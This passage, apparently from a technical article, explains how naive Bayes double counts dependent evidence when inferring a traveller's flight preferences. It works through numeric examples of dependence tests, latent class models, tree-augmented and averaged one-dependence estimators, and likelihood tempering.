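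Bickel and Levina give an example where this guarantee fails, and it closely resembles a person's mood. If one shared factor gives every pair of observations the same correlation, c, then K is (1 + (n − 1) × c) / (1 − c), which grows without limit as the number of observations, n, increases. With c = 0.2, and a best possible rule that is wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives:

| Ratings from one traveller | K | Highest naive error rate |
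|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 9% |
| 100 | 26 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 251 | 42% |

The naive rule reaches these error rates if the preference shifts half the ratings equally and doesn't affect the rest. Suppose 50 ratings concern fares and 50 concern the weather, and the traveller's mood influences all of them. The weather ratings reveal the mood, so the best rule uses them to correct the fare ratings. The naive observer ignores them because, on their own, they are unrelated to the preference. If the preference instead shifted all 100 ratings equally, the naive rule would make the same choices as the best rule, and the shared mood would affect only its confidence.

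### Ranking travellers

Some tasks require ranking people instead of classifying each one. An airline with 100 free upgrades, for example, might want to find the customers most likely to care about comfort. Zhang and Su (2004), in *Naive Bayesian Classifiers for Ranking*, measured ranking quality with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. On 15 data sets, naive Bayes had an average AUC of 90.4%, compared with 85.3% for C4.4, a version of C4.5 designed for ranking. Naive Bayes was significantly better on eight data sets and significantly worse on four.

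Naive Bayes can rank items correctly even when it misclassifies some of them. Suppose an item belongs to a class if it has at least 8 of 25 features, and every combination of features is equally common. Domingos and Pazzani showed that naive Bayes wrongly assigns items with 6 or 7 features to the class. Zhang and Su proved that it still ranks every member above every non-member, so its only error is that its threshold for membership is too low.

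Double counting distorts a ranking when some people repeat themselves more than others. Suppose one traveller books the cheapest flight and mentions it twice. Naive updating treats this as three independent signs of caring about price, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, and gives odds of 64:1. The correct odds are 4:1, because the mentions add no new evidence. A second traveller gives two unrelated signs of caring about price, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 3, which gives odds of 12:1. The naive ranking wrongly places the first traveller above the second.

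### Choosing on someone's behalf

The results for classifiers carry over best to a website that recommends one of a few flights and lets the traveller refuse. The recommendation is either right or wrong, a mistake does little harm, and the site only has to identify the most suitable flight. An agent that acts for the traveller usually needs to know more than which flight is most suitable, even before it considers whether to ask a question.

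Suppose the agent can book a cheap flight, a roomy one, or a middling one that suits both sorts of traveller fairly well.

| | Value if price | Value if comfort | Expected value at 0.80 (correct) | Expected value at 0.94 (naive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Middling | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Roomy | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Both probabilities make price the most likely preference, but only the correct one leads the agent to the middling flight.

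The best argument for the naive rule in this example is that the loss is small, 0.5 per booking. If the value of the middling flight were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the two probabilities would lead to different bookings on 14% of trips, and the average loss over all trips would be 0.1. The bookings differ mainly when the options are nearly equal in value, so choosing the wrong one loses little.

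This argument can fail when some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose some comfort-minded travellers have bad backs, so the average value of the cheap flight to a comfort-minded traveller is −90, and the middling flight is worth 3 to everyone. Using the naive Bayes probability of 0.94, the agent calculates that the cheap flight is worth about 4 and books it. Using the correct probability of 0.8, the flight's expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90, or −10. Domingos and Pazzani left to future work the case where losses differ between kinds of mistake.

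When there are many possible preferences, the single most probable one matters even less. Lin and colleagues' flight game had 390,625 possible preferences, and an agent that planned only for the most probable one could pick a flight that suited almost none of the others. The agent should average over all the possible preferences, which requires knowing how probable each one is.

A preference can also be a quantity, such as the most a traveller would pay for extra legroom. If the answers are all equally noisy and equally correlated, the naive observer takes the same average as the correct one and is mainly wrong about how sure to be. Their estimates differ only because they give the prior different weights. Suppose travellers' limits average $20 with a standard deviation of $10, and this traveller gives ten answers that average $40. Each answer is typically $10 off, and the errors have a correlation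 of 0.2. The correct estimate is $35.60, give or take $4.70, and the naive one is $38.20, give or take $3.00. An agent would buy a $25 seat on either estimate. However, Zhang and Su note that naive Bayes works poorly in general for predicting quantities. Real people's answers also rarely have such uniform noise and correlation.

An evaluator who scores only one booking can also miss an error that affects later ones, because the agent keeps using the same estimate. Suppose the naive odds are 16:1 that the traveller cares more about price than comfort, and the correct odds are 4:1. Both favour the cheap flight, so the agent books the right one. The traveller then does something that favours comfort by 10:1. The correct odds are now 2.5:1 for comfort, but the agent still favours price by 1.6:1 and books another cramped flight.

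## Testing for dependence and modelling it

An observer who needs an accurate probability, and not just a best guess, has to find out how strongly the channels depend on each other once the preference is fixed. The usual measure is conditional mutual information, which Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt (1997) use in *Bayesian Network Classifiers*. For a booking, a, and words, u, it is

I(a; u | θ) = Σ P(a, u, θ) × log [P(a, u | θ) / (P(a | θ) × P(u | θ))],

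where the sum runs over every combination of booking, words and preference. The fraction is the ratio R from earlier, so the measure is the average logarithm of R. It is zero if the channels are conditionally independent and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, it comes to 0.38 bits for travellers whose words only name the flight. If they name the flight half the time and describe their preference the other half, it comes to 0.09 bits.

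The value of I in a real sample is almost never exactly zero, so the observer needs to know how large a value chance could produce. Langseth and Nielsen (2006), in *Classification using Hierarchical Naïve Bayes models*, use the standard result that if the channels are conditionally independent and the sample of N people is large, 2N × I follows a chi-squared distribution, where I is calculated with natural logarithms. With two preferences and two yes-or-no channels, 2N × I would then exceed 5.99 only one time in twenty.

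Suppose a travel agency knows the preferences of 50 past customers, and their behaviour matches the true probabilities. If the words only name the flight, the statistic is 27, which leaves little doubt about the dependence. With the half-and-half mixture it is 5.9, so the agency could easily miss a dependence that lowers the correct odds from 16:1 to 6:1.

The naive odds can still be correct when the value is high, because R cancels if it is the same in both groups. The agency should therefore estimate the dependence factor as well as test for dependence.

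### When nobody knows the preference

These calculations need a sample of people whose preferences are known, but an observer normally can't see preferences. The observer has only pooled data on price-minded and comfort-minded travellers, in which the channels would be correlated even if they were conditionally independent given preference.

The observer can still ask whether two hidden groups, with independent channels inside each, could have produced the data. Statisticians call this a latent class model. It has one unknown for the size of the first group and one for each channel in each group. *On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation* (2020) gives the number of unknowns as J × (K + 1) − 1 for J groups and K yes-or-no channels. The data supply the frequency of each combination of answers, but the last frequency adds no information because it follows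 from the others.

| Yes-or-no channels | Numbers in the data | Unknowns for two groups | Left over for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | None |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | None |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 20 |

With two channels, many different models fit perfectly. Suppose again that the words only name the flight. Out of 1,000 travellers, 375 book the cheapest flight and say "the cheapest one", 125 book it without saying so, and 500 do neither. Here are two models that match these figures exactly, both with independent channels inside each group:

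| | Size of group 1 | Group 1 books it / says it | Group 2 books it / says it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 100% / 75% | 0% / 0% |
| Model B | 37.5% | 100% / 100% | 20% / 0% |

In both models, everyone who books the cheapest flight and says so belongs to group 1. An observer who assumed that group 1 was the price-minded travellers would give "price" a probability of 1, when the correct probability is 0.80.

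Three channels are enough to determine a single model, except for which group is which. *Identification of discrete concentration graph models with one hidden binary variable* (2010) proves this for yes-or-no channels. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) extends this kind of result to quantities, such as prices paid, by dividing each scale into bands.

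However, the only model that fits may be the wrong one. Suppose the agency also records who books a budget hotel, which 80% of price-minded and 20% of comfort-minded travellers do, independently of everything else. The only two-group model that fits then divides travellers by whether they booked the cheapest flight. It fits because the remark is unrelated to the hotel among people who made the same flight booking, so the channels are independent within each group. The agency would mistake these two groups for the price-minded and comfort-minded travellers.

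A fourth channel reveals the mistake. Suppose 80% of price-minded and 20% of comfort-minded travellers take the bus from the airport. Among those who booked the cheapest flight, 68% choose the budget hotel and 68% take the bus. If these choices were independent within this group, 46% would do both, but 52% do. No two-group model with independent channels fits all four channels.

The agency now knows that some of the evidence is dependent, but not which pieces. It could link the remark to the flight, which is correct, or it could keep "booked the cheapest flight" as the hidden group and link the hotel to the bus. Both models would fit equally well.

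### Blaming the wrong pair

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they estimate the accuracy of several tests and no test shows for certain who is ill. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four yes-or-no tests. The first two were dependent among people with the disease, and all other pairs were conditionally independent. For each of 504 combinations of accuracy, sample size and other settings, they simulated 1,000 data sets and fitted a model that assumed conditional independence between all the tests.

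Standard checks showed that the model fitted badly in 65% to 74% of cases, depending on the method. The range was 42% to 59% with 500 patients and 80% to 87% with 5,000. The checks were much worse at finding the cause, picking out the dependent pair 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly picking out the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time.

Checks for dependence can point to the wrong pair of tests, as they did in one setting where all four tests were 90% accurate. The first two tests were dependent and agreed on 87% of patients, while every other pair agreed on 82%. The independence model could fit the higher agreement only by overestimating how well the first two tests detected the disease. It then predicted 86% agreement for those two but only 79% for the last two, so the last two looked like the pair with unexplained agreement. Stronger dependence made the checks less likely to find the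 right pair. The checks worked as intended in some settings where the last two tests were much more accurate than the first two.

The false assumption also typically led the model to overstate the share of ill people whom the dependent tests detected, by a median of 9 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for those shares contained the true value only about 18% of the time. An agency that fitted such a model to travellers could likewise start with exaggerated likelihoods and then double count them.

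Okkaoglu and colleagues say that researchers should ideally decide which tests are dependent from knowledge of how the tests work. The agency knows, for example, that "the cheapest one" can name a flight. It can't allow for every possible dependence, because four channels make six pairs, and one extra unknown per pair in each group would add 12 unknowns when the data can support at most six more. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes the two most common ways to add dependence: a separate term for particular pairs, or an unobserved trait of each person that affects several results.

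Data from more than one population can help too, as *Prior Precision, Prior Accuracy, and the Estimation of Disease Prevalence* suggests for tests in animals. Suppose the agency has bookings and remarks from business travellers, holidaymakers and students. Each population supplies three numbers, nine in all. If price-minded people behave alike in all three populations, and comfort-minded people do too, there are only seven unknowns: four likelihoods and three group sizes. The agency could then test independence with only two channels. But price-minded business travellers may not talk like price-minded students, and the agency couldn't use this test to distinguish that difference from dependence.

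Missing records make the model harder to determine. If the agency has no record of travellers who do none of the things it tracks, the data can determine a two-group model only with at least four channels, according to *On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation*.

### Other sources of evidence about dependence

An observer who already trusts the prior and the separate likelihoods can test independence with only two channels, because there is nothing left to estimate. If the words describe the preference independently of the booking, 255 out of 1,000 travellers should book the cheapest flight and say "the cheapest one". If the words only name the flight booked, 375 should. If the prior and the likelihoods are right, a count close to 375 is strong evidence against independence. A count close to 255 is less conclusive, because a positive dependence in one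 group could offset a negative one in the other.

Researchers can also give people a preference and ask them to act on it, as Lin and colleagues did in their flight-booking game. Since the researchers know the preference, they can calculate conditional mutual information directly. This works well for dependence that comes from language, such as remarks that name a flight. It is less informative about dependence that comes from budgets and moods, since a player spending imaginary money has no reason to worry about rent.

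The observer can also check predictions about later choices. Suppose 375 travellers have booked the cheapest flight and called it "the cheapest one", using the phrase only to identify it. An observer who gives "price" a probability of 0.94 expects 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 76% (287 people), to book the cheapest flight on their next trip. The true share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68% (255 people). A gap of 32 is unlikely to be chance. But the later choice must not be affected by whatever linked the earlier observations. If the cause was a tight budget that hasn't ended, the travellers will book cheap flights again and the naive prediction will look better than it is.

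In 1979, Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method for estimating error rates without knowing the right answers. They applied it to several doctors' assessments of the same patients. The method starts with a guess at each patient's true condition, uses it to estimate how often each doctor makes each mistake, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing. It assumes that the doctors' mistakes are conditionally independent.

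Later researchers needed to relax the independence assumption for weak supervision, where many rough rules label training data in place of people. Two rules that look for the same phrase will agree more often than their accuracy can explain, and with enough rules and cases, a program can use this extra agreement to estimate which rules are linked. An observer of one traveller has only four channels (bookings, words, corrections and ratings), the same number that Okkaoglu and colleagues had.

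### Modelling words that follow a booking

An observer who knows how a remark depends on a booking can account for this directly by using the chain rule and keeping P(u | a, θ), the term that naive Bayes replaces. Lin and colleagues' mixture, given earlier, supplies this term. It gives weight α to N(u | a), the probability of the words if they only name the flight, and weight 1 − α to D(u | θ), their probability if they only describe the preference. The next table shows this calculation for a traveller who has booked the cheapest flight, with N = 0.75, and D = 0.6 for a preference for price and 0.15 for a preference for comfort.

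| α | Says "the cheapest one": price | Says "the cheapest one": comfort | Likelihood ratio of the remark | Correct odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 16:1 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 2.1 | 8.5:1 |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 6:1 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 4.8:1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 4:1 |

Even a small tendency to name the flight (α = 0.25) reduces the correct odds to slightly more than half the naive odds.

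The overall likelihoods are the same in every row, so we cannot estimate α from data on words alone, however much we collect. At α = 0.5, for example, price-minded travellers make the remark 67.5% of the time after booking the cheapest flight and 30% of the time after booking another, for an average of 0.8 × 0.675 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6. For comfort-minded travellers, the average is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.15.

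To test the mixture on real language, Lin and colleagues paired workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each pair played six games of six rounds, with a new secret preference for each game. This produced 2,568 remarks from 813 games. The researchers kept the 91 highest-scoring games for testing, so the test remarks came from pairs who communicated unusually well.

The program had access to the remarks and the three flights on offer, but not to which flight the player wanted. It therefore added up the possibilities:

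P(u | θ) = α × Σ N(u | a) × P(a | θ) + (1 − α) × D(u | θ),

where the sum runs over the flights. Lin and colleagues assumed that players always had their best flight in mind, and set α to 0.5 without fitting it to the data. The next table compares the accuracies given earlier, for picking the right flight from a new set of three, with those of imaginary observers who know a few of the eight parts of the preference exactly and nothing about the rest.

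| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Knows two parts of the preference | 51.5% |
| Reads remarks only as naming a flight | 52.8% |
| Reads remarks only as describing a preference | 57.8% |
| Equal mixture | 59.1% |
| Knows three parts of the preference | 60.2% |
| Uses the better pure reading in each round, with hindsight | 62.9% |
| Knows four parts of the preference | 64.7% |

The gain from the mixture is real but modest, and it doesn't measure the harm done by double counting, because the program was never given a booking and so had no separate evidence for the words to repeat. The mixture gave it a better likelihood for the words. Measuring double counting would have required giving the program the player's chosen flight as well, then comparing the mixture with a naive product. The 3.8 points between the mixture and the hindsight score suggest that a fixed α is too crude. Some remarks clearly name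 a flight and others clearly describe a taste, so a better model would set α according to the wording.

The model also multiplies evidence from different rounds as if the remarks were conditionally independent. But players' remarks overlapped from round to round, whereas the flights they wanted kept supplying new evidence about every feature. Reading remarks as descriptions helped most at the start of a game, and considering the flights helped more as the game went on. The mixture thus accounts for the dependence between a remark and the flight it refers to, but not for the dependence between successive remarks.

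Later systems have taken up parts of this approach. *QuickLAP*, described earlier, starts from the exact chain rule but replaces each spoken remark with a proposed change, μ, to the estimated preference. A language model produces μ with a description of the correction in its prompt, so μ may partly repeat the correction. For each feature, the update is

new weight = old weight + (σ² × Δ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1),

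where Δ is how much the correction changed the feature, σ² is the uncertainty about μ, and Λ is the confidence in the old weight. Suppose Λ, σ² and Δ are all 1. The correction alone would raise the weight by 1. If μ only repeats this and is also 1, the formula gives (1 + 1) / 2, which is still 1. Here the repetition affects only the confidence in the new weight, and *QuickLAP* doesn't carry that confidence forward to the next correction.

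The test results are consistent with this. With a simulated robot arm, the error was 0.102 for corrections alone, 0.043 for μ alone and 0.044 for both, so the correction added nothing to a proposal that already took it into account. But in a driving study with 15 non-experts, using both gave a significantly lower error than using either alone. They often used indirect phrases such as "move to the right lane", which were harder to convert into a change of preference.

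*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that can also ask questions. For example, a cook says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and boils water. Both suggest pasta, but they come from the same plan, so the boiling water may add little to what the cook said. The robot fetches pasta and then asks whether the cook wants red or white sauce. It asks only when it expects to learn enough to justify interrupting. Asking about something the cook has neither said nor shown is a good way to get evidence that doesn't repeat what the robot already has.

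Other work avoids the problem by using a single kind of evidence. In the flight task that Tsvilodub and colleagues used, the assistant learns only from the user's choices, so there are no words that could repeat the same evidence.

### Adding the shared cause to the model

When a budget or a mood links the channels, the observer can add it to the model as a latent variable and sum over its possible values, as the CLIPS assistant does with plans. This is how the earlier example of comfort-minded travellers who are short of money arrived at odds of 4.9:1 instead of 16:1. The model also shows what to ask next. Suppose 20% of price-minded travellers are short of money too, though it makes no difference to their behaviour. A traveller books the cheapest flight, says "the cheapest one", and then answers a question about money:

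| | Price | Comfort | Odds for price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of money | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.096 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.096 | 1:1 |
| Not short of money | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.384 | 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.0375 = 0.0015 | 256:1 |

The booking and the remark are worthless as evidence if money is tight, because everyone who is short of money behaves the same way, but otherwise they are far stronger evidence than even the naive product implies. An observer who only lowered the odds to 4.9:1 would have the right probability for now, but couldn't tell how much it depended on whether money is tight.

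The probabilities are hard to find. Someone has to specify how common tight budgets are and how they affect behaviour, which adds unknowns to a model that the data may already be unable to determine. Researchers can estimate these probabilities if they have complete records for other people.

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, use such records to predict how people want an AI assistant to answer. A person who wants detailed explanations often also wants worked examples, so one answer is evidence about other preferences. Their method, CAPE, represents each user by a latent variable z. In one version, z is the user's type, and after each answer the method updates

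P(z | answers) ∝ P(z) × ∏ P(answer | z).

It then asks the question whose answer should reveal most about z. The tests covered medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, with 50 simulated users for each problem. The method could ask about five of 15 criteria, and a typical user cared about only two to four. Its final responses matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a model that learned which questions to ask through trial and error (reinforcement learning). It also needed 2.5 to over 15 times fewer interactions and had about 12,000 parameters, compared with the other model's 8 billion. Bose and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the learned links between preferences, since choosing questions adaptively saved only about one question per conversation.

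The latent variable in CAPE links preferences to each other, but it doesn't link an action to a remark about that action. The product in the formula is a naive Bayes update on the user's type instead of on the preference. If a tired person answers every question with "keep it short", the method will count each answer as independent evidence that they are the type who likes short answers. The simulated users answered questions without volunteering anything, so the results don't show how often real people's moods would cause this mistake.

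Langseth and Nielsen's method builds latent variables automatically from cases whose class is known, in these steps:

1. Find the two observations with the strongest evidence of dependence, using the chi-squared test.
2. Replace them with a new variable that has one value for every combination of the two.
3. Merge values of the new variable for as long as this improves a score that rewards good predictions and penalises extra parameters.
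4. Keep the new variable if it makes the classifier more accurate on cases left out of the training, then start again.

For travellers whose words only name the flight, the combinations that occur are "books it and says so", "books it silently" and "neither". The first two both favour price by 4:1, so merging them loses no information. The new variable then has two values, "booked it" and "didn't", and the remark drops out of the calculation. The method can also handle the joking traveller from earlier, because one value of the new variable could be "says 'lovely' in earnest or 'dreadful' as a joke".

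On 22 standard data sets, this method came first or tied for first among eight methods on 12, and was significantly worse than the best on two. Naive Bayes came first on six and was significantly worse than the best on another six. But the most strongly dependent pair isn't always the one that matters most for classification. Langseth and Nielsen give an example in which the method first merges two nearly identical observations, and combines the observations that determine the class only in the next round.

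### Letting each observation depend on one other

A full table of dependences needs too much data, and naive Bayes allows for none. Friedman and colleagues proposed a compromise called tree-augmented naive Bayes, in which each observation can depend on the preference and at most one other observation, its parent. The joint probability is

P(θ, x₁, …, xₙ) = P(θ) × ∏ P(xᵢ | θ, parent of xᵢ).

To choose the parents, the algorithm calculates the conditional mutual information between every pair of observations. It then links all the observations without forming a loop, choosing the links with the largest total mutual information. It picks a starting observation, directs the links away from it, and adds an arrow from the preference to every observation. Friedman and colleagues proved that no other tree makes the training data more probable.

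For 20 yes-or-no observations, the tree needs 39 numbers per preference, while naive Bayes needs 20 and the full table needs over a million. The tree is exact when a traveller books the cheapest flight and then mentions it in three separate remarks, provided each remark depends only on the booking. The booking becomes the parent of every remark, and the odds stay at 4:1, whereas naive Bayes gives 256:1.

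Each probability is now estimated from fewer people, so it is less reliable. Friedman and colleagues therefore smoothed each estimate by blending it with the overall frequency, as if five extra cases had shown that frequency. Suppose the agency knows of five price-minded travellers who booked another flight, and none of them said "the cheapest one". If 37.5% of all travellers say it, the smoothed estimate is about 19% instead of zero. On a data set of 148 medical cases, smoothing raised the tree's accuracy from 66.9% to 85.0%, compared with 79.7% for naive Bayes.

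Across the 25 data sets, the smoothed tree was generally more accurate than naive Bayes. But when an algorithm could draw any arrows, the resulting network was significantly better than naive Bayes on six data sets and significantly worse on six. The algorithm's score rewarded a good description of how the observations relate to each other, which matters little for predicting the class. On two data sets with about 35 attributes, the network used only five of them to make predictions.

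Webb, Boughton and Wang, in *Not so naive Bayes*, avoid choosing a tree at all. Their method, averaged one-dependence estimators, makes each observation in turn the parent of all the others and averages the results:

P(θ, x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ average over i of [P(θ, xᵢ) × ∏ P(xⱼ | θ, xᵢ)],

where the product runs over the other observations. It uses an observation as a parent only if its value occurs at least 30 times in the training data. If none qualifies, the method reverts to naive Bayes.

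On 37 data sets, its average error rate was 20.4%, against 21.9% for naive Bayes and 21.6% for tree-augmented naive Bayes. It had a lower error rate than naive Bayes on 22 of them and a higher one on eight. The largest gains came with plenty of data. On about 11,000 handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 13.2% to 3.7%. Like most tests of naive Bayes, these measured how often the answer was right and did not check whether the probabilities were accurate.

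One parent per observation is not enough when a single cause affects everything a person does. Suppose price-minded travellers make the cheap choice 80% of the time on each occasion. Suppose also that 20% of comfort-minded travellers are short of money and choose the same way, while the other comfort-minded travellers make the cheap choice 5% of the time. The next table gives the odds that a traveller is price-minded after a run of cheap choices.

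| Cheap choices in a row | Naive Bayes | One parent each | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16:1 | 4.9:1 | 4.9:1 |
| 4 | 256:1 | 7.5:1 | 5.0:1 |
| 10 | 1,048,576:1 | 26:1 | 5.0:1 |

The tree and the average both give the figures in the third column. They remove most of the error, but the odds still grow past 5:1, where they should stop. Only a model that includes the budget limits the odds correctly.

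How much data these methods need depends on the problem, but Webb and colleagues' largest data set gives some idea. They trained each method on samples of 23 to 47,104 cases. With 23 cases, the averaging method was identical to naive Bayes. It had the lowest error rate with 184 and 368 cases, but the tree had a lower one on larger samples. Of the agency's 50 customers with known preferences, about 25 have booked the cheapest flight and 19 have said "the cheapest one". Both figures are below 30, so the averaging method would revert to naive Bayes and return odds of 16:1.

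## Discounting evidence without modelling the dependence

A travel agency that knows the preferences of only 50 customers can't reliably estimate how remarks depend on bookings. It can still reduce double counting by giving the evidence less weight than the naive rule does. This requires little or no knowledge of what causes the dependence, but it usually loses some information.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

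Tempering raises the likelihood to a power w, usually between 0 and 1, before combining it with the prior:

P(θ | a, u) ∝ P(θ) × [P(a | θ) × P(u | θ)]^w.

Setting w = 1 gives the naive rule, and at w = 0 the observer learns nothing. The traveller's booking and remark are worth 12 decibans under the naive rule. Setting w = 0.5 reduces them to 6 decibans, or odds of 4:1, which is correct if the remark only names the flight. Setting w = 0.65 gives odds of about 6:1, which is correct if the remark names the flight half the time and describes the preference the other half. If the evidence is a single observation counted k times, the correct value of w is 1/k.

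The power applies only to the likelihood, because the observer counted the prior only once. In the earlier example, where comfort-minded travellers are five times as common as price-minded ones, raising the likelihood to the power 0.5 gives the correct odds of 1.25:1 for comfort. Raising the naive posterior odds of 3.2:1 for price to the same power gives 1.8:1, which still favours the wrong preference.

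Zaidi, Cerquides and colleagues (2013), in *Alleviating Naive Bayes Attribute Independence Assumption by Attribute Weighting*, describe a 1976 study in which Hilden and Bjerregaard used this method on data from patients in Copenhagen with acute abdominal pain. Hilden and Bjerregaard argued that the correct power for the likelihoods is 0.5 if symptoms come in correlated pairs. On their data the best power was as low as 0.3, which they took to mean that only three symptoms in ten provided independent information.

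Zaidi and colleagues tried fixed powers on 73 data sets and measured the root mean squared error of the probabilities.

| Power | Data sets with lower error than naive Bayes | Data sets with higher error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 55 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 35 | 37 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 53 |

A mild discount usually helped. The average error was lowest at a power of 0.5, so a heavier discount helped on fewer data sets but by more. Learning a single power for each data set reduced the error on 52 data sets and increased it on six. Classification accuracy benefited little, rising on 30 data sets and falling on 25.

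Each channel can also have its own power:

P(θ | a, u) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ)^w₁ × P(u | θ)^w₂.

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.3, the booking counts in full and the remark multiplies the odds by 4^0.3, or 1.5, for a total of 6:1. Raising both likelihood ratios to the power 0.65 gives the same total for this traveller. For a traveller with no recorded remark, however, it would reduce the evidence from the booking from 4:1 to 2.5:1, although there is nothing to double count. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) uses the same approach in larger statistical models, tempering the influence of individual components.

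Zaidi and colleagues argue against giving the largest weights to the most informative observations, as many weighting schemes for naive Bayes do. They say the weights of two identical observations should add up to one, however informative the observations are, and an independent observation should keep a weight of one. Their method keeps the naive likelihoods and searches for the weights between 0 and 1 that minimize squared error on cases with known answers. The error was lower than that of naive Bayes on 54 data sets and higher on 13. Classification improved on 49 and worsened on 17, so separate weights fixed some wrong choices that a single power applied to all the likelihoods could not.

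### Choosing the power

Statisticians face a similar problem when a full likelihood is too hard to compute and they instead multiply the likelihoods of small pieces of the data to get a composite likelihood. Cooley, Davison and Ribatet (2009), in *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes*, simulated measurements at 20 locations and multiplied the likelihoods of all the pairs. Each measurement was in 19 pairs and so counted 19 times, which made the posterior much too narrow.

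One of their corrections raises the composite likelihood to a power k. With a single unknown quantity,

k = H / J,

where H is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the true value and J is the variance of its slope there. If the pieces are independent and the model is otherwise correct, H equals J and k is 1. *Adjusted composite likelihood for robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (2021) recommends this property for any such correction: it should approximately return the ordinary product when independence holds.

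We can calculate k for a traveller who gives n answers about the most they would pay for legroom. Each answer has an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of c. The slope of the naive log-likelihood is the sum of the errors divided by σ², so

H = n / σ²

J = n × [1 + (n − 1) × c] / σ²

k = 1 / [1 + (n − 1) × c].

This is the effective number of observations divided by the actual number. For ten answers with c = 0.2, the power is 0.36.

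With p unknown quantities, H and J are matrices, and k is p divided by the sum of the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J. A single power is then a compromise. Suppose a traveller gives four answers about legroom that all share the same error, and four about avoiding stopovers with independent errors. Each answer is typically $10 off. The eigenvalues are 4 for legroom and 1 for stopovers, so k is 2/(4 + 1) = 2/5.

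| Typical error of the estimate | Legroom | Stopovers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| Naive | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| With a power of 0.4 | $7.90 | $7.90 |

The tempered observer is still too sure about legroom and is now not sure enough about stopovers. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that one power can't in general correct the uncertainty about every quantity. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) gives the condition under which it can, that J is proportional to H. Cooley and colleagues also propose a correction that stretches the posterior by different amounts in different directions, but this requires a matrix of constants. To estimate J for either correction, the observer needs many independent batches of evidence about the same preference. Cooley and colleagues had 50 in their simulation, but few travellers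 take that many unrelated trips.

A well-known alternative is to choose the power that predicts best. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, studied a model that was wrong about noise, not about dependence. Half of their data points were scattered at random around a flat line and the other half lay exactly on it, but the model assumed equal noise everywhere. With 100 points, ordinary Bayesian updating fitted an overcomplicated curve, while a power of about 0.4 gave good predictions. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, finds the power as follows:

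1. Take a candidate power and update on the first observations with it.
2. Calculate the negative log-probability that each hypothesis gives to the next observation, and average these over the tempered posterior.
3. Repeat this for every observation and add up the results.
4. Choose the power with the lowest total.

The more usual Bayesian approach is to average the hypotheses' predictions before taking the logarithm, but in the experiments this tended to give powers close to 1.

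SafeBayes would fail for a traveller who says "the cheapest one" on every trip out of habit. Travellers who care about price are more likely to use the phrase, so an observer who moves towards "price" faster will predict the next remark better. The algorithm would therefore select a power of 1, and ten remarks would give odds of a million to one instead of four to one. Predictions within a single record are a poor test for double counting because repetition makes the next observation easy to predict.

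McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that the power has almost no effect on predictions once the sample is large enough for the posterior to concentrate. Many powers then predict about equally well, so comparing their predictions does not clearly identify the best one. If an observer counts the traveller's booking ten times, the naive odds are 1,048,576:1, and a power of 0.5 reduces them to 1,024:1, but in both cases the observer gives a probability of about 0.80 that the traveller will book the cheapest flight next time. They also found that the power can matter in small samples, but that cross-validation, which tests predictions on observations left out of the fitting, mostly chose a power of zero or infinity in those samples.

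Other ways of choosing the power also disagree. In regression experiments in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026), the power chosen by SafeBayes settled at a constant as the sample grew, while the power chosen by one form of cross-validation shrank towards zero when the model was wrong. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) examines a method that picks the smallest power at which simulated data resemble the real data. For a standard regression model with an uninformative prior, the method's choice is fixed before anyone has seen the data. It was usually the smallest power considered, and the resulting prediction intervals were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from more reliable methods.

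The most direct solution is to estimate the power from separate cases with known answers, which *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) calls straightforward. About 19 of the agency's 50 customers will have both booked the cheapest flight and said "the cheapest one". If 15 of them care about price and four about comfort, the odds are 3.75:1, which is 16:1 raised to the power 0.48. But if the split had been 17 to two by chance, the power would be 0.77, so 50 customers give only a rough estimate of the power.

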